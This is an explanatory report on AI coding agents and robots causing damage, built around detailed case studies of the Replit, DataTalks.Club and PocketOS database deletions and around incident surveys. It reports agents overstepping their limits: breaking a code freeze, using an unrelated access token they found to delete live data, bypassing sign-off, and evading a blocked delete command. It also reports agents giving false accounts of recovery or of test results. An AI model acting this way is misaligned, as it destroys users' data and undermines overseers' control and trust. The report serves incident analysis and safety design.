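# Damage caused by autonomous AI agents and robots outside vehicles, and whom the public blames for it

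## What does it mean for an AI agent, and not its user, to cause damage?

An AI system can wipe a company's database because a person ordered it to, or while fixing a bug for someone who never mentioned deleting anything. The company loses the same data either way, but in the second case no human decided to delete it.

AI agents are AI systems that pursue a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions, with limited human control over each step. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents, of which 24 came out or gained major new agent features in 2024 or 2025. Agents write and run code, operate websites and email, and handle business routines such as updating customer records. Some have destroyed data that their users depended on, and some have acted on systems that belonged to strangers. Industrial robots, which work without a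 person at the controls, have injured and killed workers for decades.

One claim is that people blame AI more readily, and feel more disturbed, when a machine visibly acted on its own than when a person used AI as a tool. Testing this claim requires a careful definition of "on its own".

### How an agent works

Lassiter and Bent (2026) note in *Defining AI Agents* that the word "agent" has no standard definition and that leading developers emphasize different things. OpenAI emphasizes completing tasks independently on someone's behalf, while Anthropic emphasizes a model's control over its own process and its use of tools. The typical agent has a fairly simple design, which Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes as a large language model (the kind of system that produces text in chatbots) using tools in a loop.

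The loop begins when a user states a goal, such as repairing a login page that rejects customers. A program sends the model the goal and a list of tools, which are functions for reading a file, running a command, clicking a button or sending a message. The model produces text that names a tool and gives the details of the call. Ordinary software, not the model, then executes the call and adds the result, perhaps an error message or a failed test, to the model's next input, and the model produces another call. This repeats until the task is complete, the model outputs a question for the user, or the program reaches a preset limit, such as a maximum number of rounds.

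Many of these calls succeed only if the agent holds credentials, which are the passwords, keys and access tokens that an outside system uses to recognise who may do what. A database that receives a valid key will usually carry out the command whether an engineer typed it or a model generated it. An agent's tools and credentials therefore largely set the limit on the damage it can do. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, which writes and runs code and commands on a developer's machines or servers. Kiro was assigned to fix a bug. It inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed the two-person sign-off that Amazon required for changes to production (the live systems that customers depend on), and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for roughly thirteen hours.

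A missing credential can act as an unintended safeguard by making an AI agent stop and ask for access, but not if the agent already holds a credential with broad access. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled half a million completed turns of the coding agent Claude Code and found that requests for missing credentials or access made up 12 percent of the reasons the agent stopped without a human interruption.

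A chatbot without tools can do harm only through a person who acts on what it wrote, for instance by running malicious code that it generated. An agent can do harm directly, which Staufer and colleagues see as the new risk. A single product can be both chatbot and agent. ChatGPT, for example, can answer questions and act on websites from the same window, and users may not anticipate which request will trigger a real action.

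Scripts also act directly, and a badly written one can erase a disk. But a script performs only the steps its author wrote, so any deletion comes from a line that somebody typed. Anthropic similarly distinguishes agents from "workflows", in which language models follow a path that programmers laid out in advance. Developers use agents for open-ended problems, where they cannot predict how many steps the work will take. For the same reason, nobody can review all of an agent's possible actions beforehand, and an early mistake can compound over later steps.

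### Three levels of autonomy

For the claim about blame, autonomy means how far a system chooses its own means or goals instead of following step-by-step instructions. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) distinguishes three levels of autonomy, which the database example can illustrate.

| Level | Who sets the goal | Who sets the means | Example |
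|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Human | Human | A user orders an agent to wipe a database, and it does |
| Medium | Human | AI | A user asks for a bug fix, and the agent wipes the database as a step towards it |
| High | AI | AI | An agent wipes the database for an end that nobody gave it |

Real incidents do not always fit neatly into one level. Agents break large goals into smaller ones, so a deletion that the user sees as a means can also be, for a few steps, a goal that the agent generated. A workable rule is to place a case at the medium level if the action served the human's task, however badly. That level includes Kiro's outage and unrequested deletions such as the one a coding agent carried out at the company PocketOS. The high level is much harder to illustrate with real incidents. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, reserve the top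 grade of their own goal-complexity scale for systems that can generate their own goals without bound.

Other scales measure supervision instead. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, rank agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They imagine a computer-use agent (one that operates websites, files and programs on a person's behalf) that is asked to research the economic impact of generative AI, and they keep its model, tools and request fixed while the user's role changes. When the user is an operator, they plan the research and the agent suggests search terms. When the user is a consultant, the agent plans and carries out the research, occasionally asking for direction. Because the agent's ability is the same in both cases, Feng and colleagues conclude that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy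 separately from its capability.

The phrase "fully autonomous" can refer to either kind of scale. Staufer and colleagues put browser agents at the top two levels of the supervision scale because some of them offer no way to intervene once a task has started. But a browser agent that books a flight unwatched is only choosing how to do what somebody asked for, so it is at the medium level in the table.

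How much control a user has over a coding agent depends partly on its settings. Claude Code by default requires the user to approve each action. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval about 20 percent of the time, and that the share passed 40 percent by 750 sessions. When a tired engineer approves a deletion without checking it, the agent still chose deletion as a way to do the task, but the engineer had a chance to stop it. Such chances seem to be common. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, 73 percent appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. These figures come from late 2025 and early 2026 and rely on classifications by Anthropic's own model, which did not have access to everything customers had built around it.

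Many industrial robots rank at the bottom of this scale, although they seem to be the clearest case of machines acting alone. ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), the international standard for robotics terms, defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks from current state and sensing, without human intervention. A welding arm that works through the night meets that definition, but it follows what ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), a draft revision of the standard, calls a task program, a set of instructions for motion that a human programmer prepares. The programmer may create it by moving the arm by hand through the desired positions, and can also fix the path between them. People have then set both the goal and the means, so an arm that strikes a worker while following such a program has not chosen either, even if no one was at the controls.

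In some robots, AI changes this only slightly. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, describes computer vision that recognises objects, reads barcodes and sorts goods. A sorting robot with such a system chooses which item to pick up, but the rest of its task is fixed, so it ranks slightly above the low level. The trade outlet Home of Welding describes a further step, "physical AI", in which robots train in virtual environments and operate by experience instead of programming. If a person names the task and a learned model generates the movements, the robot belongs at the medium level alongside coding agents. The same outlet expects wide adoption of AI in robotics over the next five to ten years, which suggests that most robots now in factories are of the older kind.

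A more autonomous machine is not necessarily more dangerous. A preprogrammed robot arm can kill a person, while a far more autonomous agent can harm no one if it acts only inside a simulation. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat an agent's environment separately from its autonomy because changes in the physical world persist and nobody can simply reset them.

### Cause, blame, liability and intention

News reports of such incidents tend to mix four questions: what caused the harm, who is to blame, who must pay, and whether the machine "wanted" anything. A person can consistently believe that an agent caused a deletion, that the manager who gave it an access key with full permissions is to blame, that the company owes its customers compensation, and that nothing in the software wanted anything.

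The usual starting point for deciding what caused a harm is the "but-for" test, which counts an event as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. In the bug-fixing case, many events pass this test. The data would have survived if the agent had not run the command, if the user had not made the request, or if the manager had not issued the key. The database host's failure to ask for confirmation may also pass. Choosing one of these as *the* cause is a further judgment, which Carro and Lagnado call cause selection. "The AI caused it" may therefore be true but leave out most of what led to the harm.

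Blame is the moral judgment that someone or something is at fault. It usually depends on what a party intended, what it could have foreseen and which rules it broke, so a party can cause damage without being blameworthy. The user who asked for a bug fix started the events that led to the damage, but may have done nothing wrong, or may have been careless in leaving the agent unattended. The claim about public reaction concerns only whether people blame software, though philosophers can dispute whether software can deserve blame.

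Liability is a legal duty to pay, and only a person or an organization can bear one. Courts normally require factual (but-for) causation before finding someone liable, but they also weigh legal doctrine and policy. Blame and liability can fall on different parties. For example, an employer may have to pay for an employee's mistake without having made any mistake itself. Liability for damage caused by an AI agent always falls on someone other than the agent, however much people blame it.

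An AI agent can be autonomous enough to wipe a database unasked, whether or not it wants anything. Engineers write that an agent "chooses" or "pursues" things, and agents write in the first person, which can make them seem to have desires. Wang and colleagues recount that after a Replit coding agent deleted a founder's production database in July 2025, its report began "I deleted the entire database without permission". The same model that issued the commands produced that sentence, which is weak evidence of any inner state. Staufer and colleagues use verbs like "chooses" as shorthand for computation, and by autonomy they mean only automation without a human in the loop, not a will of its own. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel likewise do not require an agent to have human-like mental states, since a robot can cross a room without having beliefs about it that resemble a person's. People's impressions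 of desire may still affect whom they blame, which is a reason to measure those impressions separately.

### A claim in two parts

The claim about public reaction has two parts, and either could be true without the other. The first is that people shift blame onto an AI when it visibly acts on its own. The second is that they find the incident more disturbing. A person might blame only the company that deployed an agent and still find the agent's conduct frightening, or might blame the agent without being very disturbed.

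Testing the statement about blame requires comparisons that hold the harm constant and vary who chose the means. Carro and Lagnado did this in experiments about a fictional AI that hacks a bank. At the low level, the user tells the AI to infiltrate the accounts, and at the medium level he asks it only to "generate money quickly". Participants rate each party's causal role and blame on separate scales, along with how far each could have foreseen the outcome and how likely the loss would have been without that party. The results would support the statement if blame rose for the AI and fell for the user as the AI took over more of the choice. Evidence against it would be that the AI's blame stayed flat, that people called the AI the cause but withheld blame, or that blame shifted from the user to the developer instead.

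The two cases in the comparison differ in the user's guilt as well as the AI's autonomy, since only the person who orders a crime has done something wrong. If people blame the AI more when a harmless request goes wrong, they may be responding to its autonomy or merely to the absence of a guilty human. Adding a case in which an AI faithfully carries out an innocent instruction that unexpectedly destroys the data would help to separate these explanations, because it involves neither autonomy nor a guilty human. The word "visible" needs its own test, in which some participants learn that the AI chose its means and others read about the same damage without that detail. Answers about invented stories also need checking against real incidents, where victims, reporters and courts assign blame in less tidy circumstances and the companies involved have reasons to blame one party or another.

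Researchers could test the statement about disturbance by measuring fear, anger, unease and the sense that something similar could happen again. The cases compared must again match in the size and kind of harm, because comparing a factory death with AI-assisted fraud would mostly measure how people feel about death. Stronger reactions to the unrequested deletion than to the ordered one would support the statement. Equal reactions would count against it, and so would greater alarm at the person who gave the order, which is a real possibility because malice frightens people too. Press coverage is weaker evidence, because an incident can draw attention for a famous victim or a quotable confession, and readers may find it more funny than alarming.

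## How do coding agents come to delete data that nobody asked them to delete?

The people involved have described three such deletions step by step. They happened on the coding platform Replit in July 2025, at the course provider DataTalks.Club in February 2026 and at the software company PocketOS in April 2026. Each time, an agent doing routine work ran into an obstacle and destroyed live data while trying to clear it, using broader access than the job required. Most of the evidence comes from the people who lost the data and the companies that sold them the tools, who agree on the main events but less on the details.

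### Replit, July 2025

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin spent nine days using Replit to build an application for SaaStr, the community and events business he runs for people who start software companies. Replit users describe software in plain language and an agent writes and runs it, a practice known as "vibe coding". By the eighth day, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, Lemkin was having to work around changes he hadn't requested and made-up data. He declared a code freeze, meaning the agent was to change nothing without his permission. SaaStr later counted eleven warnings in capital letters, and the agent's standing instructions file contained the same rule.

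The agent then ran database queries that came back empty. According to the explanation it generated afterwards, transcribed in 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer*, it had run `npm run db:push`, a command that typically changes a database's structure to match the definition in the code. The agent wrote that it had treated the command as safe because a tool had reported "No changes detected". The live database lost its records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

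The order of events is less certain than this suggests. If the queries came back empty because the database was already empty, the command cannot have emptied it. The agent's first message to Lemkin suggested that something had cleared the data since his last login. But Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed on X that the agent had deleted production data, and NDTV quoted him promising a post-mortem to determine exactly what had happened.

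On Replit at the time, the development and live versions of an application shared one database, which Lemkin had not realised. An agent working on the development version could therefore destroy live data without a stolen or borrowed credential. The code freeze existed only as text in the agent's input, and nothing in the software enforced it. On 20 July Lemkin posted that nobody could enforce a code freeze in products like Replit, and he wrote that the agent broke his again seconds after that post.

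Rollback, Replit's function for returning an application to an earlier saved state, restored the data. The agent had told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that rollback could not restore a database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reproduced his 19 July post reporting that the rollback had worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses. SaaStr says the agent was wrong about rollback because it had no access to Replit's internal documentation.

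Within days, Masad announced separate databases for development and production. According to Replit's current documentation, agent sessions connect to the development database. If Replit had used this setup in July 2025, the agent's command would have wiped test data instead.

### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

DataTalks.Club offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, lost two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries from its course platform. He described how it happened in a newsletter post, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, and a Rootly interview, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

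On the evening of 26 February he was using Claude Code to move the website of a different project to Amazon's cloud, AWS. He managed his cloud systems with Terraform, a program that creates and removes machines, networks and databases according to configuration files. Terraform keeps a record, called the state file, of everything it has built, and the command `terraform destroy` deletes whatever that file lists. To save perhaps five to ten dollars a month, Grigorev put the new website into the same Terraform setup as the course platform. Claude Code recommended keeping them apart, and he overruled it. Then:

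1. Grigorev had changed laptops and left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the cloud account as empty and planned to create about a hundred resources, where he expected five or six.
2. He was running the agent in a mode that skips permission prompts, so it had begun creating them before he took in the number. He stopped it, but some duplicates of his live systems already existed.
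3. He told the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those. Meanwhile he fetched his Terraform folder, with the real state file in it, from the old laptop.
4. The agent unpacked that folder and replaced the new state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. Grigorev did not notice.
5. Some duplicates would not delete cleanly one at a time. The agent proposed `terraform destroy` as "cleaner and simpler". This seemed logical to Grigorev, and he let it run.

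The command removed the platform's database, network and servers. The automatic snapshots disappeared too, because AWS deletes them with their database, which Grigorev had not known. He upgraded to a support plan that added about 10 percent to his bill, and AWS staff found a snapshot that he could not see from his account. They used it to restore the database, including one table of 1,943,200 rows, 24 hours after the deletion.

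The setup mistake on the new laptop, to which Fortune (2026) traced the loss, explains the duplicates but not the deletion. If the old state file had stayed on the old laptop, `terraform destroy` would probably have removed only the duplicates. The old file was dangerous because it still correctly listed the production system, although Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) describe it as stale in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*. Grigorev's instruction covered only the new resources, but the command acted on a file that listed the old ones.

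This case fits the description "nobody asked" less well than the Replit case, because Grigorev had asked for a much smaller deletion and saw the command that deleted his data before it ran. He does not blame Claude. He told Rootly that if he had been working by hand, he would never have unpacked his production state into the working folder and then run the command, because he knows exactly what the command does. His approval did little to protect the data because he did not know that the agent had changed what the command would delete.

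### PocketOS, April 2026

Car rental businesses use software from PocketOS, a small company, for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task for PocketOS in staging, the test copy of the system. The company's founder, Crane, published a long account on X the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS's database, gave its own account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

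The agent hit a credential mismatch: the login details in use were not the ones the system required. Instead of stopping to ask, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway. This required an access token, which the agent searched for and found in a file unrelated to the task. It then sent Railway a single request to delete the volume. Railway's software accepted the token and carried out the request immediately. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

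Deleting the volume erased the live database and the backups that PocketOS could see. The most recent copy that Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect their cars, and the rental businesses had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported a 30-hour outage. The figure probably comes from Crane's post, where he wrote that after thirty hours Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. By then his customers were working again from the old backup, which had large gaps in its data. According to Computing, Railway recovered the data after two days, and Abdelwahab wrote that the customer had all of it back. The harm was therefore mostly disruption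 and a weekend of emergency work, much of it done by small rental businesses that had never dealt with Cursor or Railway.

### What would have saved PocketOS's data

A login problem in a test system led to the loss of three months of bookings only because at least five conditions held at once. Changing any one of them would have prevented or reduced the loss.

| Condition on 24 April | Change | Likely result |
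|---|---|---|
| The agent treated deletion as a fix and did not ask first | An agent that stops at an unexpected credential error | No loss, but no written instruction guarantees this |
| A long-lived token sat in a file that the agent could read | Short-lived tokens, kept off the developer's machine | The agent finds no usable token |
| The token allowed every operation, including deletion | A token that can only manage web domains | Railway refuses the request |
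| Railway deleted at once, without confirmation | A 48-hour delay before any deletion becomes final | An interruption, then an undo |
| The visible backups disappeared with the volume | A recent copy elsewhere that PocketOS can restore itself | A loss of hours or a day of data instead of three months |

PocketOS had created the token only to add and remove web domains, and Crane wrote that he had no idea it could also delete volumes. He complained that every Railway token is effectively "root", with power over everything. Abdelwahab replied that Railway offers tokens limited to one workspace, or to one project and environment, but conceded that its token-creation process made the broadest kind the easiest to choose.

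Both descriptions could be accurate, because the limits Abdelwahab lists for those tokens restrict where a token works, while Crane also wanted limits on what it can do there. A token confined to staging could not have deleted a production volume. But a token for managing a live service's domains presumably has to work in production, so only a limit on its operations would have helped.

Crane's first demand was for a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself. One of his suggestions was typing the name of the volume, which an agent could do as easily as a person. Approval by text message or email would be harder to get around, provided that the agent has no access to the phone or inbox. Grigorev, who drew a similar lesson from his own loss, told Rootly he had seen a post about a user of OpenAI's Codex who had blocked the standard command for deleting files. According to the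 post, the agent wrote a short program that did the same thing.

Delaying deletion looks like the best single change, because it would have limited the damage whichever token the agent used and whatever mistake led to the request. Railway already kept volumes recoverable for 48 hours when a user deleted them through its dashboard. An earlier engineering post by Abdelwahab includes code that deleted data immediately, rather than after a delay, if certain details, such as the user's identity, were missing. Requests like the agent's deleted data immediately until that week, and Tom's Hardware later reported that Railway had extended the delay to them.

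Separate backups would also have helped. Wiping a volume on Railway deletes its backups, as the company's documentation warned, so PocketOS lost its most recent copies along with the original. Railway also kept "disaster backups" at another site, and Kaya and colleagues credit the recovery to Railway's own backups. But Crane could not see or restore the disaster backups himself, and his customers had to manage without them for two days.

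### Why written rules did not hold

Lemkin had declared a freeze, Grigorev had told his agent not to touch production, and PocketOS had both Cursor's built-in rules and its own. The rule that Crane's agent later quoted forbade "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git is a program for tracking versions of code, so read literally, the rule did not cover a storage volume. Broader wording might have helped, but a rule in a prompt is only part of the text from which a model produces its next step, so it only makes some outputs less likely. Permissions are enforced by separate software, which checks each request and refuses any that are not allowed, whatever the model produced. Crane made the same distinction when he called system prompts "advisory, not enforcing".

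Kaya and colleagues, who develop a database tool, tested how much permissions matter by giving small open-weight models, most with 4 to 12 billion parameters, ordinary-sounding jobs on a fictional shop's databases. They compared each database's default access with the restricted access its vendor recommends for applications. In one job, they told the agent that the disk was 95 percent full and that it should reduce usage immediately. With default access, agents destroyed protected records that the database itself could not recover in 99 of 288 trials across eight database systems. In 48 of those trials, the only loss was a spare copy of the orders table. With restricted access, the total fell to 33. The restrictions stopped agents from deleting whole tables, but on most systems agents could still delete rows, which many applications need to do.

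The code freeze held in these experiments. The researchers told agents to change nothing until Monday and to report how many orders customers had cancelled. None of the 576 trials across the same eight systems ended in permanent loss. The agents could do the reporting task without changing anything, whereas Lemkin's agent faced a database that appeared to be empty. Agents may be much less likely to follow an instruction to leave things alone when they also have something to repair.

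Another result closely resembles the PocketOS case. The researchers had left an administrator's password in one of the shop's tables. Agents with restricted access used it in 24 of 4,032 trials, nearly always after the database had refused one of their requests. This was rare partly because most agents never came across the password. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, used the password in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw it, mostly to change a table's structure in a way its own account could not. Only two of the 24 trials ended in permanent loss. These models are far weaker than Claude Opus 4.6, so the rates are weak evidence about commercial agents, but PocketOS's setup is clearly not the only one in which a blocked agent can find a credential by chance and use it without asking.

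### Other reports from 2026

Several other cases from 2026 have much less evidence behind them. In February a director of safety research at Meta wrote on X that an agent had begun deleting emails from her inbox although she had told it to confirm with her before acting, and that she had to run to her computer to stop it. The failure she described was simpler than the one at PocketOS, since she had given the agent access to her email on purpose. In November a law professor lost a syllabus and notes.

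The claim about 48,000 files also rests on one developer's account. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reported in September that the developer had accused Claude Code of deleting 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The source was a Reddit post that has since been removed. Given such precise numbers, the developer was probably reading from a log, but without the log or a response from a second party, nobody can establish what the agent had been told to do. It is also unclear whether the files were recovered.

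The most widely reported of these stories may not involve an agent. In mid-October the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that a production company had given an AI agent access to the server that held a finished season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*, and that the agent had deleted everything. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) summarised the story under a headline that presented the agent's role as fact. The broadcaster, TV4, had confirmed only a "technical breakdown" and did not know of any AI involvement. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* repeated the claim in English the same day, while Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) treated it as disputed.

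TV4 then gave a different explanation, blaming human error and a failed backup, according to *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026). By 19 October it had denied that an agent deleted the footage, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026). The loss itself is not in dispute, since editors have to cut the whole season again and the premiere has moved from 22 November to 2027. Giving an agent unrestricted access to a server would also be a human error, so the two explanations overlap more than the headlines suggest. Still, the case does not belong among the documented deletions by agents, because the claim that an agent deleted the footage comes from anonymous sources and the broadcaster denies it.

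### What the agents wrote afterwards

Lemkin and Crane each asked their agent for an explanation and published the reply. Lemkin's agent wrote that it had deleted the database during a freeze, listed the instructions it had broken, and described a "catastrophic error in judgment" in which it had "panicked". When Lemkin asked it to rate the severity of its actions on a 100-point scale, it gave a score of 95. Crane's agent wrote "I violated every principle I was given" and went through them one by one. Crane presented this as a confession, "the agent on the record, in writing".

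A language model answers a question like Crane's as it answers any other, by generating text that fits the conversation so far. By that point the conversation includes the command, the rules and a distressed user's question about why the agent broke them, and an itemised admission of guilt fits very well. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* adds that earlier studies have found agents producing text that appeases the user, and that an apology does not show that the agent understands the consequences.

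Other evidence can still confirm some of what the agents wrote. Railway published the same deletion request that Crane did, and Crane found that the rules his agent quoted were consistent with Cursor's published rules and his own project's. But logs can't confirm the agents' stated motives, such as that a program "panicked". Nor is there independent evidence that Crane's agent guessed the volume belonged only to staging. That mistake is plausible, but the evidence for it is the agent's own text, which is why The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advised readers to treat such details with caution.

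The Replit agent also made confident statements that were wrong. It first attributed the empty database to an unknown event, then to its own command, and then told Lemkin that recovery was impossible. SaaStr wrote that this last statement nearly prevented the recovery, and accused the agent of trying to conceal what it had done. Lemkin has called the statement a lie, which would require the agent to have known the truth, but an agent without the documentation on rollback could have produced the same sentence as a bad guess. Lemkin later told Fortune that with more experience he would have challenged the statement instead of relying on it.

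Kaya and colleagues found inaccurate reports even when no angry user was questioning the agent. In at least 20 percent of the trials in which their agents caused damage, the agent left no usable account, usually because it ran out of allowed steps before it could report. At least 4 percent of the reports that agents did write missed or denied the damage. To find out what was deleted and whether it can be recovered, an owner has to check the database and ask the provider.

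Text that an agent produced before it acted is somewhat better evidence, since it cannot be a response to the deletion. Grigorev's case is the only one of the three with a published example. In his newsletter post, the agent's reason for running `terraform destroy` is that removing the resources through Terraform would be "cleaner and simpler". When he retold the story to Rootly, he said the agent found it "boring" to delete them one by one and afterwards told him, "Oh, sorry, your database is gone." In the newsletter, it only answered that the database was deleted. Grigorev seems to have added at least the boredom himself.

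## How common are these failures, and what decides how much they cost?

The deletions at Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS became public because the people who lost data wrote about them. Nobody has counted the victims who kept quiet, or the sessions in which an agent did its job without breaking anything. Researchers have since gathered public reports, read logs of ordinary coding sessions and run agents on harmless tasks in test environments. Their work explains fairly well why some mistakes do far more damage than others, but it gives only a rough idea of how often agents make them.

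### Surveys of companies

The largest numbers come from surveys paid for by companies with a commercial interest in the subject. Dataiku, which sells software for building and managing AI, commissioned a Harris Poll of 685 chief information officers in eight countries. According to The News International's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue* (2026), 31 percent of the officers said they had seen an AI agent break company policy in a way that affected the business or its customers. In the UK the figure was 53 percent.

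Other surveys found higher figures. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) takes its headline figure from a survey by the research firm EMA. In an Economist Enterprise survey of more than 800 business decision-makers, the share of organizations with a "disruptive agent-related incident" was 98 percent, according to a press release carried by the Australian news agency AAP. Rubrik, a data security company, supported that survey.

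These surveys probably measure different things. Incidents that disrupt a business should be rarer than those in which an agent does too much, yet the figure for disruption is the highest. Everyone in the Rubrik survey worked at an organization that already ran agents in live systems, which may explain part of the gap. Each respondent also had to decide what "disruptive" meant.

Surveys like these also don't measure how often agents fail, because a firm whose agents broke one rule in a million tasks gives the same answer as a firm whose agents break rules every day. In Dataiku's poll, only 49 percent of the UK officers could produce an audit trail of what an agent had done, so some answers probably rest on memory or hearsay. Dataiku and Rubrik both stand to gain if executives worry about uncontrolled agents. The surveys are reasonable evidence that many companies have had some trouble with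 agents, but they are a poor guide to how much trouble those companies have had.

### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) tried to bring the public evidence together in *The Agent Incident Registry*. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and press reports, and found 602 candidates. Merging duplicates left 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. Each record needed a retrievable source and a word-for-word quotation to support it. The researchers set aside another 52 leads that had no such source.

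Besides accidental deletions, the registry includes attacks on AI systems, cases in which a person acted on bad output, and security flaws that researchers reported before anyone exploited them. Kumar and colleagues therefore mark "realized harm" separately, meaning that a real party suffered a consequence. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted, 81 (24 percent) involved realized harm.

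That 24 percent is the share of published records with realized harm, not the chance of harm, so it depends on who publishes. One website about security research supplied 75 of the 336 records, none with realized harm. The share is 31 percent without that site and 40 percent without the ten largest sources.

The share of the registry's records with realized harm rises from 8 percent for assistants to 54 percent for fully autonomous systems. Reading this as evidence that autonomy is dangerous requires the same care, because the labels describe how much the system did without a person's approval during the event, and so form a scale of supervision. Replit's agent counts as semi-autonomous because it issued several commands without approval, but within a job a user had given it.

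The explanation is how records enter the registry. Attacks seen in real use, and safety failures without an attacker, usually become public because someone was harmed. Vulnerability reports and research demonstrations usually become public before any harm occurs. Across all 487 records, 179 of the 202 attacks and safety failures involved realized harm, compared with 5 of the 285 vulnerability reports and demonstrations. The proportions of these two groups differ greatly between levels of autonomy, as the counts for the 336 records show.

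| Autonomy shown in the event | Records | With realized harm | Attacks and safety failures | Realized harm among attacks and safety failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 7 (8%) | 7 (8%) | 6 of 7 |
| Approval required | 25 | 2 (8%) | 2 (8%) | 2 of 2 |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 40 (24%) | 52 (31%) | 40 of 52 |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 32 (54%) | 33 (56%) | 30 of 33 |

The share of records with realized harm closely follows the share that are attacks or safety failures. Of the 83 assistant records, 76 are vulnerability reports or demonstrations, in which harm is rare at every level of autonomy. Among attacks and safety failures, harm is common at every level and no longer rises steadily with autonomy. Kumar and colleagues made a similar check on the whole registry by giving each autonomy group the same mix of record types. The shares with realized harm were then 42, 41, 34 and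 45 percent, from least to most autonomous.

This does not show that autonomy is harmless. If fully autonomous agents did more damage, they would also generate more safety-failure records, so correcting for record type would hide part of the effect. A proper comparison would need the number of agents running at each level of autonomy, which the registry does not have.

Only 38 of the registry's 336 records are safety failures, meaning failures without an attacker, and 34 of those involved actual harm. These are minimum counts of incidents that became public and met the registry's rules over almost five years. A single record can represent one victim or thousands. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells agent-security products, which they disclose as a conflict of interest. Their second reviewer could see the first person's labels while checking them.

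### Reports of damaged files

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied harm to files on users' own machines in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. They collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026, of which 205 were posts on GitHub, where developers report problems with software. They excluded cases in which the user had asked for the destructive action. Of these reports, 158 described confirmed harm and 49 described a demonstrated attack. The figures on impact come from these 207 reports.

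Overwriting was the most common kind of damage, at 44 percent, followed by deletion at 39 percent and leaks of secrets such as passwords at 17 percent. Overwriting can destroy as much as deletion, as when agents replaced source code with placeholder text or cut files to zero bytes. Some of the worst losses came from small mistakes. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and wiped the user's home directory instead, because the command line reads that character as the home directory unless the command marks it as ordinary text.

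In 68 percent of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In 21 percent it recognized the harm and apologized, and in the remaining 11 percent it gave a false account, such as invented test results. The long apologies that Lemkin and Crane published are therefore not typical, though both men had asked for an explanation.

Users noticed the harm at once in 83 percent of the reports that covered this, and later in 10 percent. In 8 percent, the affected user did not notice, and security researchers reported the case. The real share of unnoticed damage is probably higher, because people don't report damage they never notice.

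### Ordinary coding sessions

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) started from records of use, whereas public reports start from a failure. It analysed 20,574 coding sessions from 1,639 software projects, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026 by developers who had made their logs public. A language model searched the logs for episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. A second pass removed claims that the log did not support, leaving 16,118 episodes.

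Nearly all the episodes were minor. In 90.5 percent, the developer lost only time or trust, and in another 8.4 percent, the agent damaged something that was easy to restore. Only 11 episodes, or 0.07 percent, involved damage that was hard to reverse. For example, agents finalized a software release without confirmation, or rewrote a project's version history and deleted work the developer had not yet saved to it.

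The 11 hard-to-reverse failures occurred in at most 11 sessions, or about one in every 1,900. This is the closest thing to a failure rate in any of these studies, but it could easily be wrong by a large factor. Developers had published many of the logs along with their projects, so a session that destroyed a project might never have appeared. The count also misses damage that developers repaired without complaining to the agent. The model's severity ratings matched the experts' in only 64 percent of a test sample, and with so few serious cases, a handful of errors would change the rate considerably.

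The rate also comes from agents that someone was watching. In 91 percent of the cases where the logs record a fix, the agent made it only after the developer objected. Command-line agents, which developers tend to leave alone for longer, were more likely to break explicit instructions, and the damage they did more often reached beyond the code they were editing.

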